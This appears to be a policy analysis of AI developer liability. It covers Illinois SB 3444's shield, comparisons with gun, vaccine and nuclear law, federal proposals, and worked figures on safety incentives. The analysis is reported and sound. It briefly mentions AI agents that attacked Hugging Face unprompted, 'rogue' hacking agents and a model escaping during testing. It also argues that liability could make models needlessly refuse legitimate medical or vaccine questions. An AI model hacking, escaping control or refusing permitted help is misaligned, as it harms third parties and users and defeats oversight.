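SB 3444's fault standard protected defendants less than PLCAA's and was closer to the amendment on reckless conduct that Senator Carl Levin tried and failed to add to PLCAA in 2005. But a plaintiff might have struggled to allege enough to reach discovery, because the best evidence of recklessness is usually in the company's own files.

The published report could have helped a plaintiff. If it revealed that a model had given useful advice on pathogens in tests, and the company released the model anyway, the report would be evidence that the company knew of the risk. But the possibility of such lawsuits would also have given developers a reason to write vaguely, and the bill let them redact material to protect security and trade secrets.

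Like New Hampshire's shield for pistol makers, an Illinois statute also could not control claims under other states' laws, and an engineered pandemic would lead people in all fifty states to sue.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the critics

OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444. Caitlin Niedermeyer, of its global affairs team, warned of "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and argued that state laws could be effective if they led towards a common federal system. Jamie Radice, a spokesperson, said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

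These are reasons to want uniform safety rules, and they support the parts of the bill that accepted European and federal commitments. They do not justify shielding careless developers from liability. A better argument for a shield is that liability could drive developers out of the market, as the fear of ruinous damages drove out vaccine manufacturers, but frontier developers have shown no sign of leaving.

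Anthropic opposed the bill. Its head of state government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That overstates the text, since developers would still have been liable for recklessness and for smaller harms. Anthropic supported another Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would have required a public safety and child protection plan and a system for reporting incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. Munis reports that SB 3261 would also have made developers liable when a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. The bill's main measures against catastrophes were disclosure and reporting.

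Legal scholars objected mainly to the fault standard. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that when a company does something highly dangerous, its liability typically doesn't depend on its state of mind. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection in exchange for meeting a very weak requirement.

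Weil also doubted that the nuclear industry's cap on liability was a good precedent. He argued that experts broadly know which rules prevent nuclear accidents but haven't agreed on which rules would do the same for AI. If the government covered the worst losses without comparable regulation, it would be giving up on reducing the risk. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI suggested compulsory insurance instead, which would give insurers a reason to work out how large the risks are.

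The politics were unfavourable as well. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project said that 90% of people in an Illinois poll opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The figure is a poor measure of opinion on SB 3444 itself, because the question he described leaves out the bill's conditions and his group opposed the bill. But it suggests that the bill would have been hard to defend in an election.

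In mid-April, within days of the first reports that it supported SB 3444, OpenAI told Politico that it would work with Illinois on a consistent framework, with enforcement and penalties similar to those in California and New York. SB 3444 had no such penalties. The statement moved OpenAI closer to the bill's critics, but the company did not renounce the liability shield.

PPC Land quotes Cunningham, the bill's sponsor, as saying it was "highly unlikely" that the final version would include sweeping liability relief, and that Illinois would continue to hold companies responsible for negligence. Without its sponsor's support for the main clause, the bill had little chance. The state senate sent it back to its Assignments committee on 22 May 2026, the last action listed on the Illinois General Assembly's page for *SB3444* (2026).

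### The law Illinois passed instead

In July Governor JB Pritzker signed a different bill, SB 315, which takes effect in January 2027. It is the first state law to require independent audits of large AI developers, whereas under SB 3444 a company could have qualified for immunity without anyone checking its work.

Injured people cannot sue under SB 315, as Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm* explains. They would have to rely on ordinary tort law. The audits could still help them, because a report that a developer had ignored its own safety plan would be useful evidence of negligence if they could obtain it.

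Illinois legislators also considered making developers easier to sue. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced the day after SB 3444, would have allowed claims for defective design, inadequate warnings and broken warranties. It would have moved liability to a deployer (a business that uses someone else's model) if the deployer substantially changed or deliberately misused the product.

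### Earlier offers of immunity for disclosure

The bargain in SB 3444 was not new. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes immunity as a "carrot" for companies that accept outside audits and publish information about their systems. In principle, a company that cannot be sued over its mistakes can be more open about them, but immunity also reduces what those mistakes cost the company.

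Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed a narrow liability shield in June 2025. Her RISE Act would protect a developer when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its model to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish technical information about the model and its limits. NBC News reported that the bill would not cover self-driving vehicles, or developers that acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct.

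In the situations the RISE Act covers, the professional has a duty to check the model's advice and can lose their licence, and the client can sue them. None of these safeguards exists when a terrorist asks a model for help, so the argument for the RISE Act does not apply to catastrophic misuse.

Under California's SB 813, also from 2025, the state would have approved private bodies to assess AI models, and a developer with a certified model would have had a defence against some injury claims. The bill required more of developers than SB 3444, because someone else had to examine the model. The danger was that certifiers would compete for developers' business by being lenient. Neither the RISE Act nor SB 813 has become law.

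### The White House clause on third parties

On 20 March 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress to override many state AI laws. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that states not be allowed "to penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". This recommendation has no exception for reckless developers, and developers would not have to publish or test anything to get the protection.

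However, the framework would let states keep their traditional powers to enforce "laws of general applicability" against AI developers, including laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. In a separate recommendation on child safety, the framework warns Congress against "open-ended liability" that could lead to excessive litigation.

Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Jenner & Block, wrote in *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the clause could lead to a significant shield like PLCAA, which protects gun makers, or like Section 230. The law firm Proskauer (2026) also thought the clause would break the chain of liability between a model's maker and its users, but not give full immunity, because states keep their general laws. Comparing the clause with PLCAA shows how much Congress would still have to decide.

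| Point | PLCAA | White House recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets protection | Licensed gun makers and sellers, and their trade associations | "AI developers", with no definition or licence |
| What it stops | Almost any civil suit, including suits by governments | States penalising developers; unclear whether this includes private damages |
| Whose misuse counts | The plaintiff's or someone else's | Only a third party's |
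| Careless supply to a dangerous person | Exception for sellers | No specific exception |
| Defective design | Exception, but not if a deliberate crime caused the gun to fire | No specific exception |
| Laws the company broke | Exception for knowing violations of laws on gun sales or marketing | States keep general laws but could not regulate AI development |
| Contracts and warranties | Exception | Not mentioned |
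| Federal enforcement | Exception for suits by the Attorney General | Unaffected, since the clause limits only states |
| Pending cases | Immediate dismissal | Not mentioned |

PLCAA and the White House proposal differ most in how they treat state statutes. PLCAA allows suits against gun companies that break sales laws, and ten states have used that exception to impose safety duties on the industry. The White House wants Congress to override state statutes written for AI developers, which would protect developers from similar laws. General laws would still apply to them, whereas plaintiffs suing gun makers have often had to argue over whether a general law qualifies for PLCAA's exception. The consumer-protection law that the Sandy Hook families used against Bushmaster would therefore be one of the safer grounds for suing an AI developer.

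How much protection developers would get in court depends largely on how judges read the word "penalize". A narrow reading covers only fines and AI-specific statutes, so a family could still sue for negligence, which is a rule that applies to everyone. A broader reading also covers ordering a developer to pay damages for a user's crime. That reading is possible because courts have sometimes treated damages awards as a form of state regulation. Under it, the promise to preserve general laws would protect much less.

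On the broad reading, the clause would threaten the Tumbler Ridge and Florida State University suits, because a third person committed the killings. It would probably not affect the Raines' suit, because the user was the one who died. It also would not protect OpenAI from California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in, because no outsider had told the agents to attack. The clause would clearly cover a biological attack by a terrorist.

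Even a narrow version of such a shield could discourage safeguards against misuse. In *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, Tran (2026) considers where a duty to design a model well ends and liability for its users' actions begins. A state can require a chatbot to respond to a suicidal user, and a company that leaves the feature out has broken a design rule. But if the state requires continuous monitoring for dangerous users, a developer can argue that the state is penalising it for what those users do. Tran expects legislatures to prefer narrow duties that can survive such a challenge. Those duties would work poorly against catastrophic misuse, because criminals may find new ways around any fixed list of safeguards.

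The White House framework is a set of recommendations, and Congress has been wary of blocking state AI regulation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such regulation from a budget bill. Republicans also disagree among themselves about liability. Two days before the White House published its framework, Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft bill that would impose a duty on developers to prevent foreseeable harm. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains that her draft would override some state AI laws but let states give people greater protection.

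### The administration's support for liability in October

By October the Trump administration was presenting lawsuits as an alternative to regulation. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Trump rejected new safeguards and said the Justice Department should intervene if models got out of control. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, his AI task force warned developers to report incidents immediately and to remedy "any and all harm".

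This is compatible with the March framework if a model causes harm by itself, because the shield would cover "a third party's unlawful conduct" and a model's escape during testing involves no third party. Both positions also rely on existing law rather than new rules for AI. An administration could, without contradiction, tell states not to write special liability laws for AI and still expect developers to face ordinary negligence suits.

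The two positions conflict when a person misuses a model. No general federal law lets the victims of a bombing or a pandemic sue a careless company, so they mostly have to use state tort law. If Congress adopted the broad reading of the March clause, it would remove the liability that Bessent and Sacks want to rely on. The Justice Department could still prosecute or sue a developer, but only if the developer had broken a federal law, and carelessness alone is rarely a federal offence.

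Existing law may also be too uncertain to replace regulation. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that the law had not settled whether AI companies had to secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users shared the responsibility. Developers have to decide how much to spend on safeguards this year, without waiting for an appeals court to settle the question.

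### Proposals to make developers easier to sue

The July attack on Hugging Face led to several bills about AI agents. Around the end of September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced one that would make developers and operators of agents liable for hacking. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the liability would be both civil and criminal. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that the senators behind the push argued it would give companies more incentive to stop rogue agents. Criminal liability usually depends on what the defendant knew or intended, so the criminal part may be hard to apply to a company that didn't expect its agents to hack anyone.

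On 7 October Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (press release, via Targeted News Service). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm done by their agents. Helping third parties makes sense because markets give the least protection to people who have no dealings with a company. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic risks the same day.

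The SAFE AI Act, another discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If "unintended" means unintended by the developer, victims might not have to prove carelessness. But "unintended actions" describes a malfunctioning agent better than a model that follows a terrorist's instructions.

An older bill, the AI LEAD Act, would reach misuse more directly. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025, and it would apply product-liability law to AI systems nationwide. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, a summary from the sponsors, argues that this would make safety a design priority rather than secondary to a quick release. Victims, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue over a defective design or a failure to warn. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product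 Liability Standards for AI Systems* notes that plaintiffs would have four years to sue and could sue over harm that happened before the law passed. Retroactive liability can compensate past victims, but it cannot change developers' past design decisions.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published two model bills for state legislatures. The stricter one, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would classify developing frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity, as courts have traditionally classified blasting with explosives. A developer would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, however careful it had been.

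The ARCH Act's threshold is almost the same as SB 3444's: 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths, injuries and property damage can add up over 12 months. The ARCH Act would excuse victims from proving negligence at roughly the point where SB 3444 would have excused the negligence itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) supports this partly on the ground that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside a few companies. Discovery is meant to give plaintiffs access to that evidence, but only if the suit gets that far.

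The ARCH Act would make only frontier developers liable. It would exempt businesses that use their models, cloud companies, universities and ordinary users, and would void any contract that makes someone else cover a developer's liability. If several developers contributed to a model, a victim could recover full damages from any one of them. Anyone who suffered catastrophic harm could sue, alone or in a class action, and so could the state's attorney general. A developer that published its model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after the release.

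The ARCH Act has a gap on catastrophic misuse. It rules out the defence that a model acted autonomously but does not mention the defence that a criminal's act was a superseding cause. Victims must prove causation even under strict liability, and the superseding-cause defence helped defeat the fertiliser suits. The institute clearly means the Act to cover such misuse, since its own example is a model that helps someone develop a bioweapon. SB 3444, the bill meant to protect developers, described that situation better, as harm a model had "materially enabled". A legislature that adopted the ARCH Act could fix the gap by adding that phrase.

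The second model bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), sets no minimum amount of harm. It would settle the argument in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* by declaring that frontier models are products. In deciding whether a model was defective, a court would have to consider its safeguards against misuse, how well they resisted attempts to get around them, and whether the developer had tested for this before release.

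Under the product bill, a developer could avoid liability by proving that someone else had substantially altered the model. The defence would fail if the developer should have known that its release would make the alteration possible. In the World Trade Center case, New York's rule protected fertiliser makers from liability even for foreseeable alterations. The bill would reverse that rule for developers that publish their weights, because they can expect some users to strip out the safeguards. Developers would also have to keep test results and safety records for six years. If they failed to produce them, a court could assume that the records would have hurt their case.

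| Proposal | Basis of liability | Who could sue | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Product liability, including defective design | Victims, state attorneys general, US Attorney General | Introduced in the Senate |
| Hawley-Murphy bill | Civil and criminal liability for hacking by agents | Prosecutors and civil plaintiffs | Introduced in the Senate |
| CLAIM Act | Liability for harm done by agents | Third parties | Discussion draft |
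| SAFE AI Act | Liability for a model's unintended actions | Apparently the third parties affected | Discussion draft |
| ARCH Act | Strict liability for catastrophic harm | Victims and state attorneys general | Model bill for states |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Defective product, with misuse safeguards as a factor | Anyone with a product-liability claim under state law | Model bill for states |

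If Congress adopted the White House framework, it could override both model bills even on the narrow reading, because the bills are written specifically for AI developers.

### Would the Senate negotiators' draft end state lawsuits?

In September 2026, Senators John Thune (the majority leader), Ted Cruz (the Commerce Committee's chair) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) were negotiating a federal bill on the most advanced AI models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would give developers a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

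It was not yet clear whether this would end state lawsuits, because the negotiators had published no text. An override of state AI laws would most naturally apply to statutes such as Illinois's SB 315. Negligence and product liability are much older and apply to every industry, so ordinary suits against developers could survive. A bipartisan House draft with similar wording would for three years stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

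Congress could remove the doubt by adding a clause that preserves state lawsuits, like the one in the 1966 car safety law. Without such a clause, developers would argue that a jury cannot call a model unreasonably dangerous after the federal government has allowed its release.

The senators would also have to decide who can enforce the new duty of care. If victims can sue over a breach, the bill would create a national standard for negligence in AI development, and losing some state claims might matter less to victims. If only the government can enforce the duty and the bill also overrides state tort law, victims of an attack could sue only the attacker, and the duty would protect the public only as far as federal officials chose to enforce it.

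## What a shield would do to an AI developer's spending against catastrophic misuse

No older industry had both the dangers of AI and the liability protection that some legislators have proposed for AI developers. The table compares the product cases with Illinois's SB 3444, a bill that would have shielded careless developers from liability for the largest harms.

| Product | Protection | Safety regulator | Victims' other remedy | Who could best prevent the harm | What researchers or officials measured |
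|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | Ban on most suits over criminal misuse | For sales, not design | Usually none | Makers (design), dealers (trafficking) | Background checks, not safety |
| Cars | None by statute; some judges rejected crash claims | Yes, from 1966 | Suing a careless driver | Makers and drivers | Road deaths |
| OxyContin | None by statute; judges often blamed the user | Yes | Little before the 2026 settlement | Purdue and doctors | Overdose deaths after the 2010 redesign |
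| Fertiliser | None by statute; judges dismissed the bombing suits | Sales rule never finished | None from the makers | Sellers, and makers if an additive works | Nothing |
| Airliners | Cap, passed after the attacks | Yes | Federal fund | Airlines, screeners and government | Payments to victims |
| Small aircraft | No suits after 18 years | Yes | Suing pilots or mechanics | Makers (new planes), owners and pilots (old ones) | Accidents and some precautions |
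| Vaccines | No design suits | Yes | Compensation fund | Makers and health agencies | Claims and payments |
| Nuclear power | Cap with compulsory insurance | Yes | Insurance pool | Operators | Payments, premiums and inspection ratings |
| AI under SB 3444 | No negligence suits over the largest harms | No federal licensing | None | Developers, above all those that host their models | Nothing yet |

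Cars, airliners and vaccines became safer mainly because officials acted or companies expected officials to act. A liability shield removes less of the pressure for safety in industries like these, because officials still press for it. No federal regulator oversaw the design of guns or fertiliser, and their makers won most of their cases and mostly kept selling the same designs. Two industries are a small sample, and gun makers were already winning before Congress shielded them in 2005. But guns and fertiliser are the two products here that buyers deliberately used to kill strangers, so they are the closest comparison to catastrophic misuse of AI.

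Paying victims does not by itself give companies a reason to prevent harm. Congress financed the vaccine fund with a flat tax, made nuclear operators share the cost of a disaster equally, and compensated September 11 victims with taxpayers' money. In each case, a company saved little or nothing by being safer.

Several other lessons rest on one industry each. The evidence that people take more care once they cannot sue comes only from research on small aircraft, and a terrorist would not respond that way. Nuclear power is the only example of insurers inspecting a dangerous industry for decades, and OxyContin is the only example of users switching to a deadlier product. Vaccines are the only clear case of lawsuits driving companies out of a market. The small-aircraft case is less clear because manufacturers had also built too many planes before a recession.

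The evidence on safety spending is the weakest. The closest to a before-and-after figure comes from aircraft makers, who said their research spending rose by more than 150% after 1994. Their shield still allowed lawsuits over a plane for its first 18 years, so the figure cannot show what a full ban on lawsuits would do.

AI most resembles guns and fertiliser, because the victims of an engineered pandemic would mostly be strangers to the developer, no federal agency licenses frontier models, and no fund would compensate the victims. The main difference is that some AI developers keep control of their product after customers start using it.

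### Hosted and published models

A developer that hosts its model on its own computers can check what customers ask, refuse dangerous requests, close accounts and strengthen safeguards at any time. Gun and fertiliser makers have no such control after a sale. A hosting developer is more like an airline, which decides who boards. Judge Hellerstein relied on that control when he distinguished the airlines from the fertiliser makers. The developer's control is imperfect. For example, the Tumbler Ridge killer opened a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI closed her first.

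A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up this control. Anyone can copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it in private. The developer cannot recall the copies, so it can prevent misuse only before release.

The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan describes options between full release and no release in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A developer can give a powerful model first to the organisations that run critical infrastructure, so that they can fix weaknesses before hackers get access. It can also limit the riskiest abilities to customers who prove their identity. Anthropic and OpenAI have both restricted powerful models in such ways.

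Ramakrishnan also points out that the law of causation can reward developers for publishing their models, which is the riskier choice. A developer that hosts its model often keeps logs, which victims can use to prove that a hacker used it, but victims of an attack with a published model may never find out which model it was.

The safeguard in the running example costs $20 million a year and halves a 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster. If victims could trace an attack to a hosted model half the time, the safeguard would save the developer $25 million a year in expected damages, so the developer would buy it. If victims could trace an attack to a published model only one time in 20, the saving would fall to $2.5 million, and the developer would not buy the safeguard.

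Negligence law partly corrects this, because a jury can decide that publishing the model was itself careless. Judges also sometimes accept weaker proof of causation when a defendant was clearly negligent. A shield against negligence suits would remove both corrections.

Openly released models also reduce the harm that a developer can prevent with safeguards on the models it hosts. Ramakrishnan cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who predicted in April 2026 that open Chinese models would match the hacking abilities of his company's latest models within 18 months. A criminal who loses access to one model could then switch to another, much as some OxyContin users switched to heroin. That would also make it hard for victims to prove that a missing safeguard caused the attack.

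Publishing a model also lets outside researchers study it, helps people defend their computers and keeps a few companies from controlling the technology. A court deciding a negligence claim can weigh these benefits against the danger.

### What negligence law already requires

Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that releases a powerful model without carefully checking how people might misuse it or adding reasonably effective safeguards. A criminal then uses the model to write a computer worm that he could not have written otherwise, and the worm causes millions of dollars of damage. They think the company could plausibly be liable under existing law. Developers would struggle to call such misuse unforeseeable, because many of them have publicly warned about it.

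The duty can also cover a model that the developer never released. Ramakrishnan cites a 2008 ruling by Florida's highest court that an organisation holding anthrax had to guard against someone stealing it to kill people. By analogy, a developer may have to protect the weights of a dangerous model from thieves. Product liability would not help the victims of such a theft, because it covers only products a company has sold or distributed.

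Following industry custom is not a complete defence. *Catastrophic Liability* describes a 1932 case in which a tugboat's owner was liable for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats didn't have one, but a radio was cheap compared with the cargo. A court could reason the same way about a cheap safeguard that no AI developer has adopted.

Ramakrishnan does not want developers held liable for everything their users do. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. Few people would blame the developer for how well the model teaches. He suggests judges may need to dismiss many lawsuits over harms like this early, with methods they already use in negligence cases.

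Nobody yet knows which claims judges will allow, and some may dismiss even strong ones, as they did in the fertiliser cases. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law strongly influence judges, has started a project on AI liability. Ramakrishnan is one of the project's reporters, or lead drafters, according to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*.

### The $20 million safeguard under SB 3444

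SB 3444's shield would have applied to harms of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. Suppose a terrorist uses a model to make a chemical weapon. Suppose also that the developer has published the documents the bill requires, was careless but not reckless, and has the money to pay the damages a court would order without the shield.

| Attack | Yearly saving from the safeguard under ordinary law | Yearly saving under SB 3444 |
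|---|---|---|
| $0.9 billion in damage, fewer than 100 people killed or seriously injured | $4.5 million | $4.5 million |
| $10 billion in damage | $50 million | Nothing |

These figures leave out the extra reward that negligence law gives a careful company, which pays no damages.

A saving of $4.5 million would justify a $4 million safeguard but not the $20 million one. Under the bill, the developer would therefore have a financial reason to prevent the smaller attack but not an attack 11 times as large.

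The threshold could even discourage a developer from limiting the damage from an attack. Suppose a monitoring system cannot stop the attack but would detect it early enough to hold the damage to $800 million instead of $10 billion, with fewer than 100 serious casualties. At a 1% yearly chance of attack, the system would prevent $92 million a year in expected harm. But a developer that had been careless in some other way would owe nothing for the larger attack and $800 million for the smaller one, so the system would raise its expected liability by $8 million a year.

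The exception for recklessness would restore some of the incentive. If victims had a 10% chance of proving recklessness, the $20 million safeguard would save the developer $5 million a year. The safeguard would pay for itself only if that chance reached 40%.

SB 3444 would change little if developers expected to win these cases anyway. If judges treated nine in ten such attacks as a superseding cause, the safeguard would save the developer only $5 million a year under ordinary law too, and the developer would reject it with or without the bill. The shield would do the most harm if courts proved willing to hold careless developers liable.

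A safeguard's price may also matter less than its side effects. Trout cites an estimate that OpenAI spent more than $5 billion on research and development in 2024, so a $20 million safeguard would have been less than 0.4% of that. Delaying a release or turning away legitimate customers could cost far more. If a filter reduced a developer's $10 billion in yearly sales by 1%, the developer would lose $100 million, twice what the safeguard saves under full liability.

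### When the harm exceeds the developer's worth

Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion and its model has a 0.1% yearly chance of enabling a pandemic that costs $5 trillion. A safeguard that halves that chance is worth $2.5 billion a year to society. It saves the developer only $50 million a year, because the developer can lose no more than its $100 billion. The developer would therefore pay $20 million a year for the safeguard, but not $60 million.

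Strict liability gives a developer even less reason to pay for safeguards that only make a disaster smaller, since the developer goes bankrupt either way. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence encourages these safeguards better. If a safer release would limit a disaster to $1 trillion instead of $5 trillion, a developer with less than $1 trillion still has some reason to choose it, because a jury may decide not to hold the company liable if it took more care.

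In another of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion of damage. It can choose from three safety programmes or do nothing. The last two columns of the table follow from his figures.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Cost plus expected harm to society | Cost plus expected damages under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
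| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but a strictly liable developer minimises its own costs with the basic one. Under a negligence rule, it would choose the advanced programme if it were sure courts would accept that as reasonable care, because it would then pay $50 million and no damages, instead of $60 million.

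Ramakrishnan's own figures show that negligence gives the developer too little incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, although he thinks the incentive is significant under negligence too. The programme costs $200 million, twice what the developer expects to lose if it does nothing. If courts demanded that much care, the developer would save money by keeping the basic programme and risking bankruptcy.

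Liability could also make a failing company more dangerous. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer facing a ruinous judgment might race to release an even more powerful system because it would have little left to lose.

Trout asked which developers would go bankrupt from a $20 billion judgment, which he considers about the most that private insurers could cover. Using 2025 figures, he concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay and that many start-ups could not. OpenAI's and Anthropic's ability to pay would depend on whether investors gave them more money. OpenAI's value has since nearly tripled, to $852 billion, but that figure reflects its share price rather than cash it could pay out, and the price could collapse after a disaster.

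Trout was surprised to conclude that the industry's main problems are the race for customers, overconfident founders, and safety research that companies neglect because rivals would share the benefit, rather than a shortage of assets. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash to cover accidents. If he is right, calculations based on expected damages overstate both what liability achieves and what a shield would take away.

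### Arguments for a shield

In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, the policy writer Dean Ball argues that innovation tends to flourish where liability is limited. His examples include COVID-19 vaccines, rocket launches and software. He thinks exposing software companies to full tort liability could halt their growth.

The frontier developers show no sign of leaving the market, though, despite dozens of lawsuits. The argument is stronger for small companies and those that publish models for free, because one large judgment could put them out of business. SB 3444 was poorly suited to helping these companies because it covered only models extremely expensive to train.

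Liability could also make developers too cautious. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If its developer had to pay whenever someone used the answer for self-harm, the model might refuse to help many people who needed the information. In biology, a similar fear could lead a developer to turn away scientists working on vaccines. The developer would undervalue their work because most of the benefit would go to other people.

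This argument is stronger against strict liability than against negligence, which penalises only unjustified risks. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who criticised SB 3444, would keep strict liability and subsidise AI work that benefits the public. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not stop a developer from blocking a particular useful answer to avoid a lawsuit.

The most troubling argument is that a developer might choose not to investigate its model's risks, because thorough testing may create evidence that the model can cause harm and that the company knew it. Victims can use that evidence to seek punitive damages, which punish a defendant on top of compensating the victim. Ramakrishnan argues that a failure to investigate is especially dangerous in AI because most of the people able to discover the risks work for the developers.

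In the nuclear industry, thorough documentation of safety management can also significantly reduce a company's liability and make insurance easier to get. Judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed this in research by Decker and Rauhut, which *Catastrophic Liability* describes. Such records help a company that acted on its own safety findings much more than one that ignored them.

A shield like SB 3444's could further discourage developers from investigating their models' risks. Under negligence law, failing to test a dangerous model can itself be careless. Recklessness requires the company to know about the risk, so a developer that avoided finding out would be safer from lawsuits. The bill's required risk summary would have done little to prevent this, because a superficial one was enough. Only complete immunity would stop developers from fearing that candid records could be used against them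 in court, but it would also remove the legal penalty for ignoring those records.

### Arguments against a shield

The main objection to a shield is that, without liability, little would make developers consider harm to strangers. One reply is that developers already spend money on preventing misuse to protect their reputations. In June 2026, for instance, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that pass queries on some sensitive topics to a less capable model. A disaster could turn the public against the whole industry, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. But Trout points out that when companies share a reputation, each has a reason to leave the spending to others.

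Another argument is that courts can adapt to new technology. A jury can compare a developer's safeguards with the best available at the time, while a regulator may still be enforcing rules written for older models. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that many separate courts are harder for an industry to influence than one agency. But slow litigation and frequent settlements delay clear rulings, which is a serious weakness when new models appear every few months.

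The best reply from supporters of a shield is that society could replace lawsuits with something more effective. Ball accepts that "liability alone only weakly incentivizes companies to mitigate against these tail risks". He suggests protecting developers that submit to a regulator or meet an agreed safety standard. An economic model by Chen and colleagues gives this some support. They find that a well-designed liability rule can deal with the ordinary risks of AI products, but regulation can work better against extreme ones.

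A shield on those terms, unlike SB 3444, could increase spending on safety if the standards were demanding and kept up to date.

### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues for stronger liability. He compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, for which the law already imposes strict liability. He argues that negligence law fails when a model does something that no known precaution could have prevented.

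Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that releasing the model can itself be negligent if the remaining danger is too great. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also notes that courts have rarely held the seller of a dangerous product strictly liable for what a buyer did with it.

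Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes punitive damages that would make developers pay in advance for the risk of disasters too large for any company to cover. When a model causes a smaller harm that could have been much worse, the court would add an amount for the catastrophe the developer had risked.

Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1.1 trillion catastrophe. It could never pay the last $1 trillion, so its expected unpaid harm is $100 million a year. If the chance of a near miss is 5% a year, a court could charge $2 billion in punitive damages for each one. A safeguard that halved both risks would then save the developer an average of $50 million a year in punitive damages.

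The method depends on estimates that a court would struggle to make. If experts put the chance of catastrophe at one in 1,000 instead, the charge would be $20 billion. The method also works only for catastrophes that tend to follow smaller accidents, and the first engineered pandemic might come without a near miss.

Developers might also learn to prevent near misses without preventing the catastrophe. A filter might stop amateurs, who cause most small incidents, but not the rare expert who could start a pandemic. Weil acknowledged this danger in the discussion of his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would address it by basing punitive damages largely on how closely the smaller harm is linked to the catastrophic risk.

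Weil's framework also includes compulsory insurance, with the amount rising as models become more dangerous, according to Harvard College (2026).

### What insurers exclude

Most businesses' existing insurance probably covers common AI mistakes, such as false information or copyright violations, because older policies rarely mention AI. But Trout reports that insurers have begun to exclude AI risks. In late 2025, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, was preparing exclusions for generative AI.

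Existing insurance policies are much less useful in a catastrophe. Trout is almost certain that they exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. They also cap what the insurer pays for a single event. He concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against catastrophic AI risks.

When an insurer excludes a risk, the developer must pay for any resulting liability from its own assets, which can strengthen its motive to be careful. But the insurer then has no reason to inspect the company or demand safeguards against that risk.

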